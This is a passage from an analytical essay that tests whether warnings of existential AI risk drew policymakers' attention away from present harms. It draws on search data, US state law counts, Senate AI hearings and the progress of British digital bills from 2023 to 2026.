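The second premise is that, if these effects occur, talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT can explain both the investment and the alarm. Executives have great influence on policy, as in tobacco and energy, where they usually play risks down. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the industry's push for self-regulation could distract from current harms, but they attribute this to ordinary business behavior rather than to talk of extinction. They also doubt that a company would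 frighten people on purpose, since frightened people tend to want more regulation. The Senate hearing of September 2026, which included a call to make companies liable for their agents, is at least consistent with that doubt.

People who doubt that warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms draw their evidence on politicians largely from California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. If warnings of extinction had displaced other concerns, one would expect the reverse. But Newsom's stated reasons for the veto included the burden on the state's AI companies, so he may have been motivated more by a wish to lead in AI than by a priority on present harms.

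Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, although they allow for some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about present harms might want developers to remove bias and abuse from training data, while someone worried about existential risk might think that ineffective. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause and is one of about five institutions behind the paper. Swoboda and colleagues assembled the version of the argument they test from editorials, interviews and blog posts, so an individual critic could reject one of its premises and still believe that distraction occurs.

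Much of their evidence comes from an informal analysis posted online in late 2023. It was an early attempt to check the claim against data on policy, internet searches, social media followers and funding. Its author works in AI governance and discloses leaning toward the camp that worries about existential risk.

The main policy evidence against distraction was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which covered present concerns such as bias, fraud, deception, privacy and job losses. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive." Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, election interference, workers' rights and privacy-enhancing technology. The author counted Britain's AI summit of November 2023 as modest evidence for distraction, since most of its sessions on risk dealt with catastrophe. The executive order is fair evidence that a government can address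 both kinds of risk in one document. It's weaker evidence about Congress, where introducing a bill takes little effort but floor votes are scarce.

The search analysis used Google data from January 2022 onward to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, people and organizations, after controlling for interest in AI generally. A rise of one standard deviation, a measure of how much a series normally varies, in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Searches for the linguist Emily Bender, a critic of the warnings, rose by 0.4, while searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. The estimates for the other ten were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

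These estimates are causal only if nothing besides general interest in AI moved both series, and the author concedes that this condition does not hold. For example, a prominent copyright lawsuit in a week without news about extinction would be enough to produce a negative estimate for copyright. Searches for copyright were also higher after the spring of 2023 than before it, so any searches lost to existential risk were fewer than those gained from other causes.

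The remaining records also suggest that the warnings did not reduce concern about present harms. Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender gained Twitter followers unusually fast around the time of the 2023 warnings. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Grants take months to arrange, so some of this money may have been decided on before the warnings. A critic may also gain followers by objecting to talk of extinction without making any progress on bias.

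The people most worried about catastrophe also kept paying attention to present dangers. *From paperclips to bombs* is a text analysis of LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in existential risk. It found that discussion moved toward tangible risks after ChatGPT's release, and that most writers discussed both existential and tangible risks.

The 2023 analysis concludes that the dispute may not be worth having. Someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility will see a shift of attention toward it as sensible, while someone who thinks it is fantasy will see the same shift as a distraction. Agreement about the risks would settle whether the shift deserves to be called a distraction, which is a judgment, but whether attention to one subject reduces attention to another would remain a factual question.

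### Do legislators follow the public?

None of this research measures whether privacy, platform or competition law weakened. The experiments measured opinions about AI, and the records from 2023 concern people and groups who work on AI's harms. Applying these findings to older laws requires assuming that legislators respond to public concerns, which research on American AI policy only partly supports.

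Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, both from 2017 to 2019, along with 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keyword lists to sort them by whether they presented AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or competition with other countries, and a message could fall into more than one category. Schiff then used statistical models to estimate how many more tweets about AI Congress sent in a week when public tweeting rose by one standard deviation.

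| Subject of the tweets | Usual number from Congress per week | Extra tweets when public tweeting rises | Increase | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Congress had little influence on the public, since a similar rise in its tweets was associated with only 2.4% more public tweets. A separate model of effects over the following weeks showed the same pattern. Public attention explained 9 to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI overall, but had no clear effect for ethics or competition.

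Schiff concludes that the public can draw Congress's attention to AI but has no special influence on whether Congress treats it as an ethical issue. The figures for ethics are less conclusive than this. Congress sent only about two tweets a week on AI ethics, so an effect of 13% is too small to detect reliably and may not really differ from the 20% effect for innovation. The people who tweeted under #AI were also unrepresentative of the public. Only 5% of their tweets touched on ethics, compared with 19% on innovation.

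Between 2017 and 2019, ethics went from almost nothing to about half of what Congress tweeted about AI, while its share of public tweets rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. A surge of concern among people tweeting probably didn't cause legislators' growing interest in ethics. So legislators could lose interest in present harms even if public concern stays as steady as Hoes and Gilardi found.

Warnings of catastrophe can also reach politicians without first changing public opinion. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil note in *AI going rogue?* (2026) that Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. Müller and Spielkamp describe a less public route. In 2022, a fellowship paid for by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risk, placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became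 one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. Such a placement could shape which AI problems a senator hears about, but it doesn't show that Heinrich dropped any other issue.

Stories about present harms also engage legislators. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and some only described the organization. Two of the researchers report in Schiff and Schiff (2024), *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, that stories about AI's social, ethical and economic effects engaged legislators as much as expert information did. The experiment didn't compare these stories with stories about extinction, so it didn't directly test whether warnings of catastrophe distract lawmakers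 from present harms.

Legislators can engage with an issue without changing policy. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) examines 63 federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020. Nearly all the events and statistics they cited to show why AI mattered were economic or geopolitical. Statements of purpose often mentioned ethics, but the concrete proposals were mainly for research funding, military uses, access to data and a larger skilled workforce. Privacy did comparatively well, partly because officials thought it had technical solutions and partly because they could present it as a way to win consumers' trust and so speed up the adoption of AI. Fairness, inequality and human rights received less attention. All of these documents appeared before the 2023 warnings, so talk of extinction can't explain why ethical concerns so seldom became policy in them.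 The wish for economic and geopolitical advantage is a more likely explanation.

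## What do counts of hearings, bills and laws show?

If legislators dropped older technology problems to work on AI, the number of laws on those problems should have fallen, or at least stopped growing. American state legislatures are the best place to check because they pass far more technology laws than Congress does, and because researchers now based at New York University (NYU) have counted those laws every year since 2022, with AI and older topics in the same tally.

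### State technology laws since 2024

States passed 238 technology laws in 2024, according to the NYU Center on Technology Policy's *The State of State Technology Policy* (2024). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives the center's figures by topic: 107 laws on AI, 48 on children's safety online and 28 on privacy. In 2025, states passed 345 technology laws, 159 of them on AI, according to *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025). The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

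| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technology laws | 238 | 345 | +45% |
| AI laws | 107 | 159 | +49% |
| All other technology laws | 131 | 186 | +42% |
| AI's share of the total | 45% | 46% | |
| Legislatures in session | 46 | 50 | |
| Other technology laws per legislature in session | 2.8 | 3.7 | +31% |

Laws outside AI grew almost as fast as AI laws, so AI's share hardly changed. Part of the growth comes from Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas, which hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. The number of laws per legislature in session still rose by about 31%.

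Some of the 186 laws have little to do with older problems. The NYU researchers use eight categories: AI, privacy, child online safety, antitrust, content moderation, taxation, cryptocurrency and data centers. Data centers became a political issue in large part because of demand for AI, and Brennen (2026) counts 37 data center laws in 2025 in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. Subtracting them leaves 149 laws on the six older topics. The 2024 total for those topics was at most 131, and probably lower, since states passed tax breaks for data centers that year. Laws on the older topics therefore grew by at least 18, or about 5% per legislature. Cryptocurrency was the only category that shrank, by 28%, so the other five together grew by more than 18.

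These calculations depend on whether one law can count under two topics, which Brennen and colleagues don't explain in their summary. If 345 is a count of separate laws, the subtraction is sound. If it is the sum of eight category totals, a law on chatbots for children could appear under both AI and child safety, and some of the 186 would be AI laws too. Double counting is unlikely to have risen by 55 laws in one year, which is the rise needed to erase the growth outside AI. A rise of 18 is possible, and would erase the minimum growth in the six older topics.

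On this evidence, state legislatures didn't drop older technology topics to make room for AI. They may have spent less time on other subjects, such as housing or farming, or passed more laws overall. The NYU series can't distinguish these possibilities because it covers only technology. It also can't show how many privacy laws states would have passed without ChatGPT, and it has almost no data from before ChatGPT's release on which to base an estimate. The center's best-known figure, a 163% rise in technology laws from 2023 to 2024, compares only the six categories that appear in both years' reports. Those categories contained at most 238 laws in 2024, and so at most about 90 in 2023, when ChatGPT was already out.

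### What the totals hide

A count of laws gives a general privacy code and a small amendment the same weight. No state passed a new comprehensive privacy law in 2025, which Bloomberg Law's *As States Fail to Pass Consumer Privacy Laws, AI Rules* (2025) attributes partly to AI. But states amended their existing codes, so the number of privacy laws didn't fall. Brennen and colleagues found the same turn toward narrow laws in cryptocurrency, child safety and AI. Legislators introduced dozens of broad bills against discrimination by algorithms in 2025, and every one failed. If AI had pushed states into passing narrower privacy laws, it would be odd for AI laws to become narrower too. A cause common to all these fields, such as legislators' caution or pressure from Washington, would explain both.

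States also mostly avoided general laws on content moderation in 2024 because federal courts were still deciding whether such laws were constitutional. One party controlled the legislature and governorship in 40 states that year, and those states passed 89% of the technology laws. Chelsea Canada of the National Conference of State Legislatures, quoted in PYMNTS (2025), says states took up both AI and privacy because Congress had set no national standard. Inaction in Congress would make the two kinds of law increase together even if neither affected the other.

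The series also leaves out some older technology issues. The NYU researchers have no category for right-to-repair laws, which make manufacturers supply parts and manuals to owners and independent repair shops. Oregon and Colorado both passed such laws in 2024 (EFF, 2025). The researchers do have a category for antitrust, but only three states changed their antitrust laws in 2024, and Pluribus News' *Lawmakers revved up tech policy pursuits in ’25* (2025) describes the 2025 total as "a handful." With numbers that low, even a complete halt would be hard to tell from an ordinary year.

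States enacted 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026, down from 121 in the same period of 2025, and the number of states enacting them fell from 39 to 29. Brennen suspects that federal pressure held some states back. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome, while leaving child safety and data centers to the states. States turned toward those exempted subjects and enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance.

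The number of comprehensive privacy laws fell from seven in 2024 to none in 2025, then rose to four in 2026 by Jones's count. Both times, the number of AI laws moved in the opposite direction, as would happen if AI laws were crowding out privacy laws. But three years are too few to distinguish this from chance, and the 2026 AI figure is incomplete because California and others went on to sign more AI bills that autumn.

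The trade association that published Jones's count could provide a second series. It publishes separate yearly overviews of AI, privacy and online safety, and CCIA (2026) released the newest, on AI, on 1 December. The overviews outline major trends and name states to watch, according to CCIA's *2025 State Landscape Online Safety* (2025). They're useful for checking which topics legislators took up, but less useful for measuring how much legislative activity there was. The association also represents companies that the laws would regulate. NYU's center has a similar problem, since it receives some of its money from the technology industry, according to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers passed 200+ tech laws in ’24, report finds* (2024).

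### What counts as an AI law?

Counts of state AI laws in 2025 run from 20 to 219, depending on the definition:

- The Consumer Federation of America, a consumer advocacy group, counted 219 AI bills signed into law.
- Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), counted 150. It included only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence."
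- MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 144 in *2025 State of State AI Policy*.
- The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* has 20, because the forum, a policy group, looked only at bills that would affect how private companies develop or use AI. It found 210 such bills.

NYU's figure of 159 is near the middle. MultiState's trend also resembles NYU's, with AI laws rising 45% from 99 in 2024. Bills nearly doubled over the same period, from 634 to 1,208, so counting bills would suggest a much sharper turn toward AI than counting laws. But bills take up little of a legislature's time unless a committee considers them.

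Many AI laws don't regulate AI companies. MultiState's earlier tally, *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), covers 136 laws from 2025, of which only 26 placed specific duties on private developers or on companies using AI. Another 19 covered only governments' own use of AI, and 26 had no requirements, for example because they set up a study group. The 2024 laws were similarly mixed. EFF lists 22 on generative AI in political campaigns and 18 that funded AI research or projects. Including the funding laws in the total makes concern about AI's risks look larger than it was, because those laws promote AI.

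The number of state bills on data centers has grown while their aim has shifted from attracting the industry to restraining it, a change that a count alone would not show. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) found that about 11% of 473 bills in the 2026 legislatures offered or increased incentives for building data centers, down from about 32% of 308 bills from the preceding few years. Brennen found the same shift in enacted laws, with Oklahoma making data centers cover the costs they impose on the electricity grid and Idaho limiting where they can get cooling water.

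### Congress and other governments

Stanford HAI counts witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. There were 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022 and 131 in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. There were still 102 in 2025. The rise in 2023 fits the idea that ChatGPT put AI on the agenda, but these counts can't show whether AI displaced other topics, because they would be the same whether the number of witnesses on privacy rose or fell.

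Technology companies and other industry groups rose from 13% of witnesses in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37% in the one that began in 2025. Government officials fell from 35% to 10% and academics from 26% to 15%. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, though an "other" category that includes nonprofits and civil society is slightly larger at 38%.

The subjects of the hearings give a little more evidence about older concerns such as privacy. Of the 283 witnesses at House AI hearings between 2017 and 2025, 18 (about 6%) appeared at hearings classed as privacy and legal matters, 20 at hearings on users' risks, rights and protections, 49 at hearings on national security and 60 at hearings on general AI governance. Privacy may well have come up in the broader categories, since Stanford HAI sorts witnesses by the main subject of the hearing. But Congress seldom held an AI hearing mainly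 about privacy.

Stanford HAI also counts AI-related federal regulations, which rose from one in 2016 to 58 in 2025. This count can rise when a government repeals AI rules, because it includes actions like Trump's January 2025 executive order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which directed agencies to suspend or cancel actions taken under President Biden's 2023 order.

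Countries in the G20 group of large economies had no AI laws on record in 2016 and passed 11 in 2025. The United States passed 25 over the decade, more than any other member, and South Korea passed 17. These totals are small enough that classifying a single law differently matters. The American Take It Down Act, one of the 2025 laws, requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a report. It could just as well count as platform governance. Another 2025 law, in Japan, aims to promote AI research and use.

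These figures would be more informative next to matching ones for older topics, but Stanford HAI tracks only AI. The 2026 edition of its index also doesn't count AI bills proposed in Congress or mentions of AI in legislatures. *Five AI policy takeaways from the new Stanford HAI Index Report* (2025), an account of the 2025 edition, reports only that proposed federal bills on AI had increased while few passed.

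Researchers could build the missing half of the comparison from records that cover every subject. The Comparative Agendas Project, which grew out of Baumgartner and Jones's work, sorts hearings, laws and other records from many countries into a common set of topics. Questions from members of the European Parliament, the European Commission's yearly work programmes and Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, all go back well before ChatGPT. Researchers would need to apply the same counting rule to both sides. If they counted AI by searching for a phrase and antitrust by looking at one committee's calendar, some of the difference between the counts could come from the methods.

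Spending figures have a similar gap. The US government put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts, grants and similar agreements between 2013 and 2024, of which $15.9 billion was grants. That money went toward developing and buying AI, so it can't be compared with a privacy regulator's budget. A test of crowding out would track the staff and budgets of AI safety institutes and of privacy, platform and competition regulators over the same period. It would also have to separate new hires from staff moved from other government jobs, because only the transfers take anything from the older regulators.

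### Inside six Senate hearings

If AI took hearing time from privacy anywhere in Congress, a likely place is the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The subcommittee, chaired by Democrat Richard Blumenthal, held six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed the 15 hours of recorded testimony from 21 witnesses.

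In 2023, 131 witnesses on AI appeared before Congress, enough for about 37 hearings at 3.5 witnesses each. Even if Congress now holds only 1,000 hearings a year, far fewer than before its cutbacks of the mid-1990s, AI hearings would have made up less than 4% of the total in their busiest year. Congress as a whole had room for both subjects, but a single subcommittee has far less, and six hearings are a substantial commitment for one.

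The older concerns remained part of that subcommittee's work. Of the six hearings in the series, three dealt with rules for AI in general, and former employees of AI companies and other insiders testified at a fourth. The other two, on the future of journalism and on deepfakes in elections, took up disputes that began with online platforms. Eight of the 21 witnesses testified at those two. These counts are only a rough measure of attention to older concerns, because Leach didn't code the testimony for them. One of the general hearings also included Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor known for work on privacy.

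Leach herself asked how industry shaped the senators' view of AI. She divided the testimony into passages of one to six lines and grouped them by theme. Industry witnesses often said, and senators repeated, that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must build it in line with American values.

Leach argues that the promised benefits of AI drew attention away from the harms of existing systems, such as automated scams. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the senators that the company's tools might one day help cure cancer, while conceding that current systems couldn't. Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that qualification. If Leach is right, hope distracted from existing harms as much as fear did. The critics of 2023 blamed warnings of extinction, but a senator who expects AI to cure cancer also has a reason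 to accept bias or lost privacy in return.

The study is weaker evidence of how much time the senators spent on each subject. Leach quotes representative passages but doesn't count them, and she set out to find industry influence. She writes that ten of the sixteen participants represented industry, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses, of whom eight are classed solely as technology industry and five others have a past or partial link to it. Some passages can also be read differently. Leach cites Blumenthal's comparison of AI to a gold rush as a sign that he thought a pause was impossible. He did think so, but he was also complaining that there were no rules and too few people enforcing the law, which is an argument for regulation.

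Hearings on older subjects have the same problem. Leach cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found that technology executives appeared at more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020 and every time presented privacy as a matter of users' choice and control over their data. Waldman thinks this definition lets companies profess to care about privacy while changing little. Congress held many privacy hearings before ChatGPT without passing a comprehensive privacy law, so losing a few of them to AI may have done less harm than one would infer from the counts.

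### What else moved in September 2026

AI safety dominated American technology policy in September 2026. After Jacob Coxon's resignation and the calls for a slowdown, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and AI executives signed a safety accord with Trump at the end of the month. If attention to AI stopped other work, one would expect to see it that month. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a good deal of other activity.

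| Field | What happened | What set the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | A federal judge refused to break up Google's advertising technology business | Court schedule |
| Child safety and platforms | California's governor signed 13 bills, one of which bars platforms from giving users under 16 autoplay and personalized feeds | Deadline for signing bills |
| Data centers | The governor signed seven bills on energy and water use | Deadline for signing bills |
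| Work | The governor signed a bill that stops employers from leaving firing and discipline to AI alone | Deadline for signing bills |
| Copyright | The Justice Department backed OpenAI in its dispute with *The New York Times* | Court schedule |

The right-hand column gives reason for caution. Courts decide cases when they are ready, regardless of the news. California's legislature finished its session on 31 August, before Coxon resigned, and the governor had until 30 September to sign or veto the bills it had passed. The votes on child safety therefore came well after ChatGPT but before the autumn's alarm. They show that three and a half years of attention to AI hadn't stopped California from regulating platforms, but they are weak evidence about the effect of the September surge.

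California's bills also mix the categories. That month the governor signed 15 bills that Lau and colleagues describe as AI bills, two on evaluators and auditors and 13 signed on the last day. The 15 exclude the child safety package, though one bill in that package requires companies that run companion chatbots to adopt crisis protocols and submit to outside audits. The month looks slightly more successful for AI policy or for online safety depending on how a researcher classifies that bill.

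Congress is a better place to look for an immediate effect, but little happened there on any technology subject. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, so the alarm didn't produce an AI law that displaced older technology legislation. The approaching midterms also left the House little time for either kind of bill. The bills that committees take up once the new Congress meets in January 2027 will be a fairer test.

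One event that month was the opposite of crowding out, because concern about AI gave competition law a new use. Four subscribers to AI chatbots filed a proposed class action claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by coordinating their slowdown, which was meant to make AI safer.

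## Did Britain's turn to AI safety in 2023 stall its other digital bills?

Britain allows a more precisely dated test than the American counts, because its government changed its emphasis on AI within a few weeks in 2023, while three older digital bills were before Parliament. The Online Safety Bill dealt with platforms, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill with competition, and the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill with privacy. Ministers also control most of the parliamentary timetable, so a bill can stall just because they lose interest in it.

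### From growth to safety

Before 2023 the British government planned to regulate AI by reusing existing regulators and their tools, with a light touch and according to how people used the technology. A March 2023 white paper, one of the steps listed in *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024), kept to that plan. The Institute for Government (2023), a think tank, explained that Ofcom, for instance, would deal with AI-generated content online.

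In April 2023 ministers announced a £100 million taskforce to build "sovereign" AI capabilities and help the economy grow. On 12 June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said the same taskforce was for "cutting-edge safety research," a change the New Statesman (2023) pointed out the next day. The Center for AI Safety had published its statement on extinction less than two weeks before the speech.

Sunak then hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain turned the taskforce into an AI Safety Institute to test such models.

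Even then, Sunak was promoting AI as well as warning about it. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* recalls that he had named loss of trust in AI as the main risk, because it could deny people the technology's benefits. So news coverage of driverless cars and possible cancer cures suited him. The taskforce's £100 million also came from money meant for building AI, not from a privacy or platform regulator.

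Critics made the distraction argument in Britain before the summit opened, for instance at a Royal Society event on 25 October 2023 that Computer Weekly covered. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, later went further, arguing that talk of existential risk often drew attention away from enforcing existing laws. It cited reporting on Sunak's plans as evidence. It also quoted Kamala Harris, then US vice president, who said in London during the summit that some present harms feel existential to the people who suffer them.

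AI Now doesn't name a British law that regulators stopped enforcing. Companies had no duties under the online safety or digital competition laws in 2023, so AI Now's complaint could apply only to older law, such as the UK GDPR. The critics' account better fits a decision in February 2025, when the new Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That narrowed what the institute tests, though the data protection and equality regulators kept their powers over biased systems.

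### Three bills in one Parliament

The parliamentary record shows how far each bill had got when Sunak gave his June speech, and what happened to it.

| Bill | Introduced | Position on 12 June 2023 | Outcome | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Bill | March 2022 | In committee in the House of Lords | Law on 26 October 2023 | Changes of prime minister; disputes over free speech and encryption |
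| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill | April 2023 | In the Commons, before committee | Law on 24 May 2024 | Lobbying over companies' right to appeal |
| Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (second version) | March 2023 | In the Commons, after committee | Lost at the 2024 election | Late amendments; the election |

The Online Safety Bill's worst delay came before ChatGPT. Ministers took it off the Commons timetable in July 2022, as Boris Johnson's government was collapsing, and brought it back in December after dropping duties on material that is legal but harmful to adults. In the summer of 2023 the main dispute was over whether Ofcom could make services such as WhatsApp and Signal scan encrypted messages. Parliament passed the bill on 19 September, and it became law on 26 October, the day Sunak gave a major speech on the dangers of AI. The government therefore completed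 its largest platform law when it was most interested in catastrophic AI risk.

Technology companies lobbied against parts of the competition bill, particularly the limits on their right to challenge the competition authority, the CMA, in court. In November 2023 ministers agreed that companies could have a tribunal reconsider fines in full. The Lords voted to undo some of these changes, but the Commons restored them. The two houses were still settling their differences when Sunak called an election on 22 May 2024.

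Ministers introduced the first version of the data bill in July 2022 and paused it that September, when Liz Truss became prime minister, about three months before ChatGPT appeared. Sunak's government replaced it with a new bill in March 2023. That November, at the new bill's last stage in the Commons, ministers added many amendments, including a power to make banks check benefit recipients' accounts. The Lords finished examining the bill in committee in late April 2024 and still had a full round of amendments to consider.

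Before Parliament closes for an election, the main parties agree which unfinished bills to hurry through, in a process called the wash-up. The competition bill passed, as it needed only a final agreement between the houses. The data bill needed much more and did not pass. Taylor Wessing's *UK AI, data and cybersecurity legislation announced in King's Speech* (2024) describes it as one of the "legislative casualties".

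The competition bill is a useful comparison for the data bill. Ministers introduced them seven weeks apart, and both went through the same Parliament, turn to AI safety and election. If attention to AI had generally stalled digital legislation, it should have held up both bills.

The comparison is imperfect because different departments led the two bills. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak created in February 2023, was responsible for AI, online safety and the data bill, while the business department led on competition. Ministers preparing for Bletchley could have neglected the data bill, which waited from May to November 2023 to return to the Commons. That six-month wait is the best circumstantial evidence for crowding out in the British record.

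The gap has simpler explanations. It included the summer recess and the start of a new parliamentary session, and ministers used the time to write their amendments. The same department got the Online Safety Bill through Parliament that autumn. Neither the summit nor the institute needed legislation, so the turn to AI safety took up ministers' and officials' time but very little time in Parliament. Minutes showing that officials had put the data bill aside to prepare the summit would change this judgment, but the critics cite no such evidence.

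Losing the bill did not clearly weaken privacy, either, because much of it would have loosened the UK GDPR. For example, it would have excused many organizations from keeping records of how they use personal data. A count of failed privacy bills would still include it as a loss.

### How copyright held up the next data bill

A dispute over AI and copyright, not catastrophic risk, delayed the successor to the data bill. Labour introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill in October 2024. That December the government proposed letting AI companies train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, and musicians, writers and newspapers objected. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the Lords and a former film director, tried to amend the new bill to make AI companies disclose which works they had used.

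The Commons passed the bill on 7 May 2025. The Lords then voted several times for versions of Kidron's rule, and the Commons rejected each one. The Lords gave way on 11 June, after ministers had promised reports on the economic effects of their copyright plans and on transparency about training data, and the bill became law on 19 June. The dispute delayed the bill by about a month. Similarly, an argument over an abortion clause held up a trafficking bill in the US Senate in 2015.

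Even with that month, the second data bill became law eight months after its introduction, while the previous one had failed to pass in fourteen. Labour's large majority probably contributed more to this difference than anything to do with AI. One side of the dispute was concerned about present harm to artists, and the other wanted to promote AI.

Copyright remained unsettled long after the Act passed. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a law firm's review of the month's rules, records another government response on copyright in May 2026. At the Labour Party conference that autumn, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) called this an overstatement, because a developer who trains on unlicensed work risks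 a lawsuit from the owner but is unlikely to commit a crime.

### Chatbots and the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act became law almost eleven months after ChatGPT's release, yet it leaves out many chatbots. The Act is designed mainly for search engines and services where users post things for one another. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it talks only to the person using it, doesn't search several websites or databases to answer, and can't produce pornography. This gap is hard to blame on ministers' preoccupation with catastrophic risk in 2023, because lawmakers had settled the bill's basic design before ChatGPT existed, and the 2023 plan did assign AI-generated content to Ofcom.

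The gap became a public problem in January 2026, when people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted the social network X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It could investigate X because users were sharing the images there, which made them user content. It couldn't investigate illegal images made with the separate Grok service. If the images were pornographic, that service only had to check users' ages.

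On 16 February the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to chatbot providers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) reports that on 18 March the Lords voted for a tougher measure, which would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. Ministers preferred to extend Ofcom's existing regime.

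The government got its power in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 248 lets a minister amend the Online Safety Act to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit serious offences that the Act lists. The minister can apply to AI companies the duties that social networks already have, such as assessing the risk of illegal content and removing it. Ofcom could then demand information from AI companies, charge them fees and fine them. This is an unusually complete case of tool reuse, since the regulator, the duties and the penalties all come from the earlier law.

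The power is also limited. In the March debate, Kidron objected that the government's amendment didn't define a chatbot and covered only illegal content, leaving out other harms to children (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The final text defines an "AI service" as an internet service that can generate content with AI, but it still covers only illegal content and offences. It also has no effect until a minister makes regulations. The Act requires a progress report by 31 December 2026 unless ministers have presented draft regulations by then. In *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026), Winston Taylor expects no new duties before 2027.

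Law firms disagree about what happened to the Lords' criminal offence. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a new offence of making available chatbots that generate prohibited content. Winston Taylor's longer list omits this general offence and includes only narrower ones covering generators of child sexual abuse images and tools for making fake intimate images.

Other work on online safety has continued. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, also from 2026, lets ministers restrict children's access to particular online services. On 8 September the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told the Commons what the government would do next to protect children online. Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) shows that the Commons turned to artificial superintelligence immediately afterwards, on the same afternoon. On 16 November ministers presented Parliament with a new Ofcom code and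 changes to four others. Under one change, services are asked to look for previously unidentified child sexual abuse images, according to Murray's *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026).

Enforcement has been slower. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows no finding against X by mid-October, nine months after the case opened. By then, Ofcom had set aside the part about children because X had fixed a flaw that let some unverified accounts see pornography. In *The Online Safety Act*, Woodhouse (2026) expects the Act to be fully in effect only by mid-2027. In the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), members discussed an Ofcom finding that children's exposure to harmful content hadn't changed significantly nine months after the duties to protect them began.

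These results are disappointing, but they don't show that AI took resources from platform enforcement. The duties began only in 2025, so there is no earlier period for comparison, and the X case is both AI and platform enforcement.

### The competition authority's work on AI

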